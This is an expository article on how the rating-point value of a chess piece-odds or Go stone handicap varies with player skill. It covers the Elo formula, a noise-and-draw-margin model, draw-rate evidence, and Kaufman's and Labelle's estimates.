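# How the rating value of a material handicap changes with players' skill level

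## Ratings, handicaps and how one is measured in units of the other

A handicap in chess or Go is an advantage that the stronger player gives the weaker one at the start of the game so that both have a fair chance. In chess, the stronger player usually removes one of their own pieces. In Go, the weaker player gets free extra moves. Most serious players have a rating, a number that predicts how well they will score against other rated players, so a handicap can be measured in rating points. If removing a knight makes the game even between two players rated 300 points apart, the knight is worth 300 points to those two players.

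A knight may be worth a different number of rating points to players of different skill. If two beginners 300 points apart come out level over a long series in which the better one always starts without a knight, the knight is worth 300 points to them. But if two masters 300 points apart played on the same terms, the weaker one would win easily, according to most published estimates. The American grandmaster Larry Kaufman has put a knight at around 1,000 points near International Master level and at perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old.

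### The Elo formula

Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, designed the rating system that bears his name for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) followed in 1970. The system predicts a player's expected score, which is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. If D is the player's rating minus the opponent's, the expected score is

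E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Equal players have D = 0, which gives E = 1/2. For a player who is 100 points stronger, 10^(−0.25) is 0.562 and E is 1/1.562, or 64%. A gap of 200 points gives 1/1.316, or 76%. At 400 points the term in the denominator is exactly 0.1, so E is 1/1.1, or 91%, and the stronger player takes ten points for every one that the weaker player takes. The formula also runs backwards. A player who scores E is performing as if the rating gap were

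D = 400 × log10(E / (1 − E))

so that a score of 64% corresponds to 100 points and a score of 76% to 200.

FIDE's rating regulations (2023) contain a table that follows the normal distribution instead of the logistic curve above, and it gives 64%, 76% and 92% for the same three gaps. *Elo Win Probability Calculator* (Labelle, 2016) compares the two curves with an example. If A scores 80% against B, and B scores 80% against C, then A should score 94.1% against C on the logistic curve and 95.4% on the normal one. The difference is harmless for ordinary gaps but matters close to 100%, where a score of 99% converts to 798 points by the formula and to 677 in FIDE's table.

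After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that sets how fast ratings move. FIDE uses 40 for newcomers, 20 for most established players and 10 for those who have reached 2400. A 1500 player with K = 20 has an expected score of 0.24 against a 1700 player, and so gains about 15 points by winning. Players who score better than expected therefore rise until their expected scores match their results.

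The formula depends on the players only through D, the difference between their ratings. A 200-point gap gives the stronger player an expected score of 76%, whether the two are rated 1000 and 1200 or 2600 and 2800. *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of University at Buffalo course notes, calls 200 points a "class unit" and places eleven such units between an adult beginner at 600 and the world champion. The absolute numbers have no meaning of their own, and FIDE's regulations call the scale arbitrary. So if a knight cancels 150 points at one level and 600 at another, the formula cannot be the cause. If the ratings are accurate, the change must come from the game and how people play it.

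Elo ratings also take no account of who has the white pieces and do not predict how often games end in draws, according to an article on Lichess, a free chess server. An expected score of 75% may mean three wins and a loss in four games, or two wins and two draws.

### Piece odds in chess

Chess players call a material handicap "odds". The odds-giver removes one of their own pieces before the first move, and the odds-receiver starts with a full set. The common odds, from smallest to largest, are a pawn, a knight, a rook and a queen. By custom the pawn is the one in front of the king's bishop, because removing any other pawn opens a line for one of the giver's pieces, which offsets part of the handicap. The giver normally plays White and moves first. In "pawn and move", a larger handicap than the pawn alone, the giver removes the pawn and plays Black.

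Odds were common in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when people played for stakes, and they served as the first rating system. A "rook player" was someone who needed a rook from a master to have an even game. Odds games are now rare in serious competition between humans, but people still play them against computers and on some websites. Chess.com has a mode that sets the handicap from the two players' ratings. Its guide, *Odds Chess*, gives a rate of roughly one point of material for every 100 points of rating gap, the same for beginners as for masters. In the guide's examples, the stronger player gives up a pawn at a gap of 117 points, a knight at 436, and probably the queen at 1,000.

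### Stones, ranks and komi in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Moving first gives Black an advantage, so in an even game White receives extra points, called komi. Komi is often 6.5 points, and the half point prevents draws.

A handicap consists of black stones already on the board when White makes the first move, usually two to nine stones on marked points. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu, for a beginner, down to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan up to 7 dan. Each rank should equal one stone, so a 3 kyu player gives a 7 kyu player four stones. Professional dan ranks are much closer together, at perhaps a quarter to a third of a stone each.

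Players one rank apart do not use a handicap stone. Instead, Black moves first and White gets no komi. Nordic Go Dojo's *Values of handicap stone settings* values this "one-stone" handicap at 6.5 points, the same as komi. Each further stone is a full free move, worth about twice as much. If 6.5 is the fair komi, then on an empty board Black is 6.5 points ahead when Black is to move and 6.5 points behind when White is to move. One extra black stone turns the second situation into the first, a swing of 13 points. A nominal handicap of N stones is therefore worth N − ½ moves, so a nine-stone handicap gives Black eight and a half.

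Because Go ranks are already in units of handicap, players can find the rating value of a stone from how often a player beats someone one rank lower in an even game. A win rate of 64% means a stone is worth 100 Elo points, and 76% means it is worth 200. Go federations and servers each use their own formula to convert ranks into winning chances, and in some of these formulas a stone is worth more at higher ranks. On the game server PlayStrategy, one Go rank equals 33 rating points below a rating of 1000, 50 points from 1000 to 1700, and 100 points above 1700. Chess.com's rule of thumb for chess does not use different values for different rating bands.

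### Engine evaluation

Chess players also measure advantage in pawns, independently of ratings. Beginners learn to count a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. A chess program, or engine, refines this count by searching through possible continuations and evaluating the positions they lead to. It gives the result as a single number, traditionally in pawns or hundredths of a pawn (centipawns). An evaluation of +1.00 means that White's advantage is worth about one extra pawn. A player who starts without a knight is down by about three pawns.

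The evaluation depends only on the position, so the starting position without a knight has the same evaluation in a school club as in a grandmaster match. This makes the evaluation a convenient measure of a handicap's size, but it does not measure how often the handicap will decide the game.

### Two ways of pricing a handicap

One method is to find the rating gap at which the handicap game is even. Labelle defines a player as "one pawn stronger" than another if the first can give a pawn and still expect to score 50%. To apply the same idea to a knight, one would have a 2000-rated player give knight odds to opponents of different ratings. If those rated 1700 score 50%, then 1700 is the break-even rating and the knight is worth 300 points in that pairing.

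The other method matches two players with the same rating, say 1700, and gives one of them an extra knight. The Elo formula then converts that player's score into rating points. If the player with the extra knight scores 76%, the knight is worth 200 points.

Pav (2025), in *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, applied a statistical version of the equal-opponents method to one position from each of about three million Lichess games. Pav modelled the result of each game using the difference in ratings and the difference in the number of each kind of piece, which separates the effect of an extra piece from the effect of skill. An extra pawn was worth about 68 rating points, a knight 195 and a queen 650. These figures depend heavily on which positions are included. When Pav included positions in the middle of an exchange, where the extra knight is about to disappear, the knight's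 value fell to 147. In positions from roughly the fifth to the tenth move, it was only 97. The analysis also pools all players rated above 1200, so it gives one average value for each piece and cannot show whether that value changes with skill level.

The two methods agree when a handicap has the same effect for all players. If an extra knight always adds 200 points to a player's strength, a 1500 player with an extra knight scores 76% against another 1500 player and 50% against a 1700 player, so both methods give the knight a value of 200 points.

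Now suppose that the rating value of an extra knight rises with skill by half a point for every point of rating, so that it is 200 points between two 1500 players and 300 between two 1700 players. Results between equally rated players don't determine the break-even opponent for a 1500 player with an extra knight, because in an unequal game the knight's value might depend on the skill of either player or some mixture of the two.

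| The knight's price follows | Break-even opponent | Price by break-even | Price between equal 1500 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| the receiver's rating | 1700 | 200 | 200 |
| the average of the two ratings | 1767 | 267 | 200 |
| the giver's rating | 1900 | 400 | 200 |

These numbers are invented, but the problem is real. Pav rounds the value from early positions to 100 points for a knight and suggests using it to equalise games between players of different strength. This is justified only if the top row of the table is roughly correct. For very small handicaps the choice hardly matters, because the players are almost equal anyway.

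A moderate number of games is enough to measure the break-even gap fairly well, because near 50% one percentage point of score is worth about 7 rating points. But between equal players, a large handicap pushes the score towards 100%, where a small change in score converts to a large change in rating. In FIDE's table, the step from 98% to 99% is worth 88 points. Strong players with an extra rook would win nearly every game, so one could conclude little from the score except that the rook is worth a lot.

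The break-even method avoids that problem but relies on wide rating gaps, where the rating system is least tested. In Pav's sample of standard games, 91% were between players within 300 points of each other. The weaker player also did better than the formula predicts. On average, a rating gap had only about 85% of its nominal effect, so a 400-point gap had the effect expected of about 340 points. Pav attributes much of this to random error in the ratings. A break-even value calculated from such ratings will be somewhat too high.

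### Whose level, and on which scale

A statement such as "a pawn is worth 200 points at 2000" is incomplete, because an odds game has two ratings. The level may be the giver's rating, the receiver's or the average of the two. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, sorted 7.7 million FIDE-rated games by the average. Labelle also uses the average for odds games, with a curve fitted by hand to published estimates and odds matches. When a 2400 player gives a pawn to a 2000 player, the curve values the pawn at 230 points, its value at 2200. The same curve gives 189 points at the receiver's rating and 280 at the giver's. In knight-odds games between masters, the players may be 600 points apart or more, so using the giver's rating instead of the receiver's can shift the level assigned to an estimate by that much.

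FIDE, Lichess, Chess.com and the lists that rank chess engines each compute ratings from games within their own pool of players, so only rating differences within one pool have a defined meaning. According to the University at Buffalo notes, Chess.com ratings run more than 200 points above FIDE ratings. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, a 2024 post from the project behind the engine Leela Chess Zero, equates Lichess ratings of 2500 to 2650 with FIDE ratings of 2300 to 2500. Engine ratings reach over 3600, but these come mostly from games against other engines and are only loosely comparable to human ratings.

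A constant offset between two rating scales doesn't change the rating value of a handicap. If every Chess.com rating were exactly 200 points above the FIDE one, a knight would cancel the same gap on both scales, and only the rating level attached to that value would differ. Stretching or compressing a scale changes the value itself. In March 2024, FIDE compressed all ratings between 1000 and 2000 into the range from 1400 to 2000 because they no longer predicted results well. The rule, which Milvang also reports, shrank every gap within that range to 60% of its former size. A 1300 player became a 1580 player, and a 1600 player became a 1760 player. If a knight had made an even game between those two, its break-even value fell from 300 points to 180, although neither player's skill had changed. The equal-opponents value would not have changed, since players with equal ratings before the adjustment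 still had equal ratings after it.

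## Theory: why the value of a fixed handicap should depend on skill

A handicap decides a game only if later mistakes do not outweigh it. Two beginners may each lose several pieces in a game, so a knight missing at the start is small compared with their later mistakes. Two masters may play a whole game without a mistake as large as a knight, in which case the missing knight usually decides the result. A simple model quantifies this argument and shows that it fails for small handicaps in games that allow draws.

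### Handicap, skill and noise

Suppose that a game ends with a margin M, the odds-receiver's final lead in pawns or points:

M = h + d + e

Here h is the handicap and d is the receiver's advantage in skill, which is negative if the receiver is the weaker player. Skill is measured by how much a player gives away through errors in an average game, so d is the opponent's average minus the receiver's. In any one game, each player gives away more or less than usual, and the noise term e is the combined effect of these deviations. Assume e is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. If draws are impossible, the receiver wins whenever M is above zero.

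Herbrich, Minka and Graepel used the same structure in *TrueSkill*, their paper on the rating system that matches players on Microsoft's Xbox Live. Each player's performance in a game is their skill plus normally distributed noise, and the higher performance wins. TrueSkill gives everyone's noise the same size. Here the size of the noise, s, depends on the players, and the rating value of a handicap rises with skill only if s falls.

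Between equal players d is zero, so the receiver wins with probability Φ(h/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability depends only on the ratio of handicap to noise. With a handicap of 3 and an s of 12, the ratio is 0.25 and the receiver wins 60% of games, which the Elo formula converts to about 70 points. If s is 6, the receiver wins 69% and the handicap is worth 140 points. If s is 3, the receiver wins 84% and the handicap is worth 290 points. On the normal curve behind FIDE's table, the handicap's value in rating points is exactly proportional to the ratio, at 286 × h/s.

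The break-even method gives the same answer as long as s is the same in both pairings. The game is even when d = −h, because a skill gap of 3 pawns shifts the margin as much as a 3-pawn handicap does. But in a real odds game the two players make errors of different sizes, and s is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 1 pawn for the giver's errors and 4 for the receiver's, s is 4.1, and nearly all of it comes from the receiver. A 3-pawn handicap then cancels a gap of 208 points, if the ratings match the players' direct results. The same handicap would be worth 152 points between two such receivers and 607 between two such givers. Under this model, it is therefore better to assign a handicap's rating value to a level nearer the receiver's rating than the giver's.

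How fast a handicap's rating value should rise with skill depends on how players improve. Suppose that better players make the same kinds of errors on a smaller scale, so that the average loss and the noise shrink in proportion. Cutting errors by 10% is then worth the same number of rating points at every level, so errors halve at fixed intervals of rating, and the value of a fixed handicap doubles over the same intervals. The *Elo Win Probability Calculator* uses a curve of this exponential form, in which a pawn is worth 26.59 × e^(rating/1020) rating points, a value that doubles every 707 points.

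If better players instead make fewer errors of the same size, the handicap's rating value rises faster than exponentially. But they might also improve by cutting out small, steady losses while blundering as often as before. Then s hardly changes, and the rating value stays flat over that range of skill. Perfect players make no errors, so s must eventually reach zero, but the model doesn't require it to fall with every gain in skill. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) found that the rate of blunders falls as ratings rise, which supports the usual assumption that s falls with skill, though it didn't measure s.

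### Adding draws

In chess, a small lead is often not enough to win. The model can represent this with a draw margin t: the receiver wins if M is above t, loses if M is below −t, and otherwise draws. The expected score between equal players is then

E = ½ × [Φ((h − t)/s) + Φ((h + t)/s)]

In an even game between the same players, the share of draws is 2Φ(t/s) − 1. The following table gives the rating value of two handicaps, one smaller than the draw margin t and one larger, with t = 1.5.

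| Noise s | Draws between equals without a handicap | Price of h = 1 | Price of h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10% | 23 | 69 |
| 4 | 29% | 65 | 198 |
| 2 | 55% | 106 | 347 |
| 1 | 87% | 108 | 585 |
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 56 | 1,268 |
| 0.2 | almost 100% | 2 | about 5,500 |

As errors shrink, the rating value of both handicaps rises at first, because a smaller s makes players more likely to preserve any lead they have. But the smaller handicap, a lead of 1, is within the drawing range, and as s falls further, mistakes that would push the lead past 1.5 become rare. Its value peaks at about 117 points near s = 1.4 and then falls almost to zero. The larger handicap starts beyond the drawing range, so only a mistake can save the player giving it, and its value keeps rising.

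For a handicap much smaller than t, the rating value peaks where s equals t. Equal players then draw 68% of their games, whatever the draw margin is in pawns. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess and its implications* (2026) gives draw rates of up to about 65–75% among elite players and 95% among top engines. On these figures, the rating value of a very small chess advantage should be highest around the elite human level and lower between engines. The comparison with elite players is only rough, because they often choose safety over winning chances, so their draw rate doesn't reflect accuracy alone.

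### Do draw rates fit?

Draw rates can be used to check the model without any handicap games. If t is fixed and s falls with skill, equally rated players should draw more often at higher ratings. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, estimated draw rates from 2.9 million tournament games played between March 2015 and February 2020. Equal players drew 27% of their games at 1700 and 40% at 2300. In the model, this means that noise at 2300 was about two-thirds of its level at 1700, so the rating value of a large handicap should be roughly 50% higher at 2300 than at 1700.

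*Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) found a gentler rise in draw rates across 24,888 games from the US Open. The fitted model gives 24% draws between equal players at 1500 and 28% near 1850. The rise is much steeper in correspondence chess, where players may have weeks for a move and can consult engines. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (Glickman, 2025) estimates draw rates of 42% at 1500 and 95% at 2500 from about 393,000 correspondence games.

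These figures could also mean that strong players are more willing to draw. A stricter test is to predict draw rates from the noise implied by material odds. Labelle values draw odds, a handicap in which a draw counts as a win for one side, at 0.6 pawns at every level and converts pawns into rating points with the exponential curve. For equal players, this predicts 23% draws at 1700 and 41% at 2300, close to the 27% and 40% that Ben-Moshe and Genesove measured. The constant of 0.6 can set the overall frequency of draws, but the predicted rise with rating comes from the odds curve. Material odds and draw rates therefore give roughly the same estimate of how fast errors shrink with skill, though the measured draw rates rise somewhat more slowly than the curve implies.

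In *TrueSkill Through Time*, Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues (2008) applied the threshold idea to 3.5 million chess games played since 1850. They first used one draw margin for everyone, then gave each player a separate margin that could change from year to year. The second version predicted results considerably better. TrueSkill keeps the noise constant, so a larger margin for strong players in TrueSkill has the same effect as smaller noise in the model used here. But individual margins also reflect style. Boris Spassky, a world champion of the 1960s and 1970s, was the best at forcing draws of the famous players they examined, and the model with one margin overestimated his skill.

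*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) recounts that the statisticians Rao and Kupper introduced a threshold for ties in 1967 to represent differences too small for a judge to notice. Davidson's 1970 alternative keeps the ratio of wins to losses the same however often players draw. In his model, more draws pull every expected score towards 50%, so even a large handicap loses value unless its effect on the win-to-loss ratio grows too. The threshold model is more plausible for material odds, because an extra queen takes a game out of the drawing range.

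### Perfect play in chess and Go

Two perfect players make no errors, so s is zero and the handicap alone determines the result. If the handicap is smaller than the draw margin, every game is a draw and the handicap is worth zero rating points. If it is larger, the receiver wins every game, and no finite rating gap corresponds to a score of 100%. If it equals the margin, the receiver's score in the formula approaches 75%, equivalent to 191 points, as s approaches zero.

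When h is below t, the receiver's average margin against an equal opponent is below the threshold for winning, so the receiver wins less than half the games. Even if all the other games were draws, the receiver would score less than 75%, which corresponds to a rating advantage of 191 points. A handicap that perfect defence can hold to a draw should therefore never be worth more than 191 points between equals, at any skill level.

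This gives a way to tell whether a chess handicap is small or large. Labelle's curve values a pawn at more than 191 rating points from a rating of about 2010 upward. If the curve is right, even perfect defence can't save a game started a pawn down, which fits with a draw margin of 0.6 pawns. With a margin of 1.5 pawns, as in the table, the pawn would be a small handicap, and its rating value would eventually have to fall as skill rises. The knight, worth about three pawns, is a large handicap under either margin.

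In Go, the margin is measured in points. Komi usually includes a half point, so the draw margin is zero, even a half-point lead wins, and the formula without draws applies at every level. If a handicap stone is worth 13 points on the board and 100 rating points, s is about 37 points. If the stone is worth 200 rating points, s is about 19 points. Near perfect play, the stone's rating value should grow without limit, and Labelle lists it there as approximately infinite.

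Some very small Go handicaps can still have no value between perfect players. If Black would win by 7 points before komi, raising komi from 5.5 to 6.5 does not change the winner. Whole-number komi also allows draws. But a full stone is a much larger handicap, so its rating value should rise steadily with skill, with no peak like the one for small advantages in chess.

### Errors depend on the position

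The model treats noise as independent of who is ahead. A similar assumption works in team sports. *Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports* (2015) found that safe leads are predicted surprisingly well by a random walk, in which each scoring event moves the lead up or down at random. In a random walk, the chance that a lead survives depends on its size divided by the typical size of the swings still to come, which is the same kind of ratio as h/s. Basketball departs from the random walk, however. *Scoring dynamics across professional team sports* (2013) found that basketball leads tend to shrink, perhaps because the ball changes hands after a score or because the leading team relaxes.

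Chess departs further from an ordinary random walk. In *Move-by-move dynamics of the advantage in chess matches reveals population-level learning*, Ribeiro, Mendes and colleagues (2012) tracked White's advantage through more than 70,000 high-level games. The changes did not follow a normal distribution, and changes at different points in a game were negatively correlated. After a quiet opening period, the advantage spread out faster than in an ordinary random walk. The model uses only the distribution of the final noise, so the path the advantage takes during the game doesn't matter, but a normal distribution is a poor guide to rare, large swings.

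In *Sliding-Scale Problems* (2018), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan describes how players lose more value per move the further the engine evaluation is from zero, in either direction. Noise that grows with the lead makes a large handicap worth less than its size suggests, so a rook would be worth less than five times as much rating as a pawn. If this part of the noise did not shrink with skill, the rating value of a large handicap would level off. But many of these errors are harmless, because a player nine pawns ahead can give back two and still win. Regan treats the effect as a matter of how players perceive value, and corrects for it.

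Regan, who also measured how the value of a pawn changes with rating, found that weaker players more often fail to win completely winning positions. This limits how much a handicap can be worth, which the normal distribution doesn't account for. If two players lose 5% of the games they should win, no handicap between them can be worth more than 512 points. If they lose one in a thousand, the limit is about 1,200 points. The table's figure of 5,500 therefore applies only to players who practically never lose a won game. Because the limit rises with skill, large handicaps are still worth more between stronger players after the model is corrected.

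The assumption that errors are symmetric is also doubtful, because a handicap gives equally skilled players different problems to solve. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* measures the danger of a position by its "blunder potential", based on the share of available moves that are blunders. Players rated 2700 blundered more often in positions with a potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did in positions with a potential of 0.3. If the player who is a knight down keeps facing the more dangerous positions, they will make more errors than an equally skilled opponent. The average of e is then no longer zero, and being a knight down is a bigger disadvantage than the knight's value of three pawns implies.

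A constant bias of this kind raises the handicap's rating value at every skill level, but it affects the trend only if it changes with skill. For example, weak opponents may not know how to put pressure on a player who is behind, which would make the value rise faster with skill. In a real odds game, the bias could also lower the value, because a strong giver can steer towards complicated positions in which a weak receiver makes mistakes.

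### How much depends on the rating scale?

Although rating points are calculated from results, the choice of scale cannot explain why a handicap is worth more points at higher skill levels. Ben-Moshe and Genesove point out that results determine ratings except for a constant that can be added to them all and a factor that can multiply them all. For example, doubling every rating and adjusting the formula to match would leave the predictions unchanged. Adding a constant doesn't change what any handicap is worth in points, and rescaling multiplies every handicap's value by the same factor, so neither can make a rising value constant across skill levels.

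Labelle notes that a rating system could be based on material odds. If one unit meant one pawn at every level, a pawn would by definition have a constant rating value, but rating differences alone would no longer predict results. On Labelle's curve, a player who is one pawn stronger scores about 60% near a rating of 1000 and over 90% near 2800. The increase in a pawn's value with skill would then appear in the scores instead of the ratings, so it reflects a real change in how much a pawn affects results.

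The eventual decline in the value of small handicaps is different, because it depends on counting a draw as half a point. If we leave out draws and convert the ratio of wins to losses into rating points, the handicap with h = 1 and t = 1.5 is worth 91 points at s = 4, 679 at s = 1 and over 13,000 at s = 0.2. Its value never falls on this scale, because losses become rare faster than wins do as errors shrink.

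The first-move advantage shows the same contrast. According to *Fairer Chess* (2021), White wins about twice as many games as Black at the highest human level, and almost six times as many when the engine AlphaZero plays. Draws also increase, so the larger ratio need not mean a higher expected score. In a forum discussion, *The shogi solution to draws in chess* (2022), one contributor describes a hypothetical engine that wins 100 games, draws 9,900 and loses none. Ordinary rating programs would put it only 3 points ahead.

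Blass (2021), in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, suggested treating a draw as an unfinished contest and playing again until someone wins. Larry Kaufman replied that rating differences usually shrink when engines get more time to think, and that basing ratings on wins and losses avoids this. Another participant posted an engine list recalculated without draws, in which Stockfish 12 was 286 points above Stockfish 11. Ben-Moshe and Genesove put the same improvement at roughly 130 points on ordinary engine scales. The lists use different games, and the recalculated ratings each have errors of more than 50 points, but one would expect a difference of this size between the two estimates when most games are draws.

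Even the choice of draw model can change ratings at the top of the scale. When Glickman fitted a new system to correspondence chess, the version that predicted results best gave many players rated above 2400 new ratings over 3000, partly because it let ratings change too quickly. Officials thought members would not accept such numbers, so the federation adopted settings that assumed fewer draws between top players and changed ratings more slowly. The rating value of a handicap for a "2500 player" in that pool would depend partly on this decision.

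The quality of play at a given rating can also change over time. By the end of 2021, after much stronger engines had become freely available, the draw rate in tournament chess had risen by about four percentage points, while the distribution of ratings had barely changed. Ben-Moshe and Genesove estimate that two players rated 2000 now produce results like those of two players rated 2144 before the pandemic. If this reflects smaller errors, as they believe, a knight should be worth more rating points at 2000 now than it was in 2019, and estimates from different decades may disagree for this reason alone.

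### Observations that would refute the model

The clearest test would measure the noise, s, and the handicap's rating value in the same group of players. The model would be wrong if engine analysis showed that errors shrink as rating rises, but higher-rated players were no more likely to win from the same large lead against equally rated opponents. A constant rating value would not be enough to refute the model, because s might also be constant over that range. In Go, a handicap stone that lost rating value as play became more accurate would contradict the model, because there are no draws to explain the decline. Without draws, researchers can't estimate s from draw rates, so this test needs engine analysis of the moves.

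Chess allows two further tests of the model. A very small advantage should stop gaining rating value once equal players draw about two-thirds of their games. If its value keeps rising well beyond that point, the draw margin is probably not fixed. The model would also fail if an advantage that perfect defence can hold to a draw were worth more than 191 points between equal players.

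## Expert estimates and human odds matches in chess

Most published figures for the rating value of a missing piece come from Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who co-wrote the chess engine Komodo and has played many knight-odds games against students. Kaufman's estimates fit the theory that a large handicap is worth more between stronger players. They agree less well on how much more, and the best-known formula for the increase is based partly on Kaufman's numbers.

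### Kaufman's estimates for a knight

In a 2008 forum post, Kaufman, then rated about 2400, put the break-even rating for students receiving knight odds at around 1800 in untimed but fairly quick games. Kaufman thought that an 1800 player could probably give a knight to a 1400 player, a 1400 player to an 1100 player, and an 1100 player to a 900 player. By these estimates, the value of a knight falls from 600 points to 400, 300 and then 200 as the players get weaker, and it might be only 50 between average eight-year-olds.

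Kaufman explains this by saying that weaker players are more likely to blunder a piece or more later in the game, which cancels the handicap. *A Pawn is as Strong as the Hand that Holds It*, on The Chess Variant Pages, gives two hypothetical extremes. If both sides played random moves and Black had no queen, White might win only 60% of the games, which would make a queen worth about 70 rating points. If Kasparov and Karpov played each other and one of them had no queen, that player would probably not draw even one game in a thousand.

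Only the 600-point figure comes from games Kaufman played himself. The lower figures are guesses about other people's games. Kaufman wrote that the value obviously had to fall in this way, so he may have based the guesses on that argument as much as on observation. His highest figure, about 1,000 points for a receiver of International Master strength, can't describe games between humans, because a 2400 player would need an opponent rated about 3400 and no human has reached 2900.

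Kaufman gave more detail in the forum thread *Human odds games* (koedem, 2019), replying to a question about fair handicaps between people. In games of about ten minutes, Kaufman was evenly matched with opponents rated 1800 at knight odds, 1600 at rook odds, 1200 at odds of a rook and a knight, and 1000 at queen odds. If Kaufman still counts as a 2400 player, the queen is worth 1,400 rating points here and the knight 600. By engine evaluation, a missing queen is 2.8 times as large a handicap as a missing knight, but it cancels only 2.3 times as many rating points. One would expect this if each pawn of handicap is worth fewer rating points to a weaker receiver.

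In the same thread, Kaufman proposed a general rule for rapid games. At an average rating of 2000, a pawn is worth 100 rating points, pawn and move 200, a knight 500 and a rook 700. At other levels, these values are multiplied by (average rating / 2000)², so a knight is worth 125 points at an average of 1000 and 1,125 at 3000. Kaufman offered the rule as a best guess and said that the squared adjustment felt about right. He added that the resulting value of 450 points for pawn and move at an average of 3000 agreed fairly well with games between engines and between engines and top grandmasters, though this comparison covers only the top of the scale.

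### The value of a pawn among masters

Kaufman's only estimate from a large collection of games dates from 1999. Kaufman searched about 925,000 games for material imbalances and kept the nearly 300,000 in which both players had FIDE ratings of at least 2300. To count, an imbalance had to last for three full moves, which excluded most positions in the middle of an exchange. For each kind of imbalance, Kaufman compared the players' actual ratings with their performance ratings, which are the ratings that would match their results.

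A player who is a pawn ahead in a normal game may have won the pawn by good play, or the opponent may have sacrificed it for an attack. Kaufman assumed that the player who was behind had, on average, compensation worth half the missing material. On that assumption, which he called arbitrary, a pawn was worth about 200 rating points. If he had assumed no compensation, the same results would have made it worth about 100.

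He checked the figure with a rough calculation from the value of moving first. An extra move was worth about 80 rating points to masters, and opening theory values a pawn at two to three moves, so a pawn would be worth 160 to 240 points to them.

Since the sample contains only masters, it can't show whether the value changes with skill. Kaufman presumed that the value was lower for weaker players and higher for grandmasters. He nevertheless used 200 points per pawn to estimate the rating of a fair opponent for Garry Kasparov, then rated 2815, at knight odds. He counted the knight as 3.5 pawns, or 700 points, which gave an opponent rated 2115.

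### Labelle's curve

Labelle fitted the curve in the *Elo Win Probability Calculator* to Kaufman's early estimates and to matches played at material odds or draw odds, either between two humans or between a human and a computer. The formula, 26.59 × e^(rating/1020), gives the following values for a pawn.

| Average rating | Value of a pawn |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 71 |
| 1500 | 116 |
| 2000 | 189 |
| 2500 | 308 |
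| 2800 | 414 |

The curve has no published margin of error. If a knight counts as three pawns, the curve stays within 30 rating points of Kaufman's 2008 estimates.

| Pairing (average rating) | Kaufman, 2008 | Kaufman's 2019 rule | Labelle's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 and 900 (1000) | 200 | 125 | 213 |
| 1400 and 1100 (1250) | 300 | 195 | 272 |
| 1800 and 1400 (1600) | 400 | 320 | 383 |
| 2400 and 1800 (2100) | 600 | 551 | 625 |

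The close match doesn't confirm Kaufman's 2008 estimates, because Labelle used them to draw the curve. Under Kaufman's later rule, the handicap's rating value falls faster towards the bottom of the scale, where it is little more than half what he had suggested eleven years earlier.

The curve also differs from the one estimate based on many games. Kaufman estimated that a pawn is worth 200 points for players rated at least 2300. The curve gives 254 or more for those players, and 200 near a rating of 2060. A different assumption about compensation could remove this difference or increase it.

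Converting pieces into pawns adds more uncertainty. Kaufman valued a knight at 3.5 pawns in 1999, but his 2019 rule values it at five times the f-pawn, the pawn in front of the king's bishop. Calculating a knight's value from a pawn's could therefore give quite different answers depending on which of his figures is used.

### Kaufman's 2024 tables

In 2024, Kaufman published a much fuller table in the magazine *New in Chess*. It uses Chess.com ratings and assumes rapid games of ten minutes per player plus ten seconds a move. The table below shows some of the fair opponents it lists, with the rating gap in brackets.

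| Handicap | 1600 gives to | 2000 gives to | 1600 receives from | 2000 receives from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 1528 (72) | 1895 (105) | 1677 (77) | 2117 (117) |
| Knight | 1341 (259) | 1637 (363) | 1949 (349) | 2570 (570) |
| Rook | 1271 (329) | 1544 (456) | 2088 (488) | 2846 (846) |
| Queen | 991 (609) | 1191 (809) | 3333 (1,733) | – |

Kaufman takes 4000 as the rating of perfect play. The last cell is empty because even a perfect engine could not be expected to score 50% against a 2000-rated player at queen odds.

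For an even game at knight odds, a 2000 player needs an opponent 363 points weaker when giving the knight and 570 points stronger when receiving it. The average rating of the two players is about 1820 in the first pairing and 2285 in the second. Under the flat rate in *Odds Chess*, a 2000 player gives a queen to a 1000 player, but by Kaufman's table the receiver would have to be rated 1191 for an even game.

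The numbers in the 2024 table follow almost exactly from Labelle's curve, so they are not new support for it. Kaufman lists an engine evaluation for each handicap: 0.71 pawns for the f-pawn, 2.81 for a knight, 3.70 for a rook and 7.95 for a queen. Subtracting 200 points from every rating and applying the curve gives the fraction of a pawn that each rating point cancels. Adding up these fractions from the giver's rating downwards reproduces the table. For a giver rated 2000, the total reaches the knight's 2.81 pawns at a rating of 1637, the same rating Kaufman gives. The other entries shown above match to within about three points.

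Kaufman therefore probably calculated the table from Labelle's curve, which rests partly on Kaufman's earlier estimates. He may have made the 200-point shift to account for Chess.com's higher ratings or for the faster games. He presumably found the results believable, and his opinion carries some weight, but the table is not independent evidence that handicaps double in value every 707 rating points.

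This also explains why the two sources seem to conflict. At a rating of 2000, a pawn is worth 189 rating points on Labelle's curve, while the f-pawn is worth 105 to 117 in Kaufman's table. The shift lowers 189 to 155, and multiplying by the f-pawn's evaluation of 0.71 gives 110, which is within Kaufman's range.

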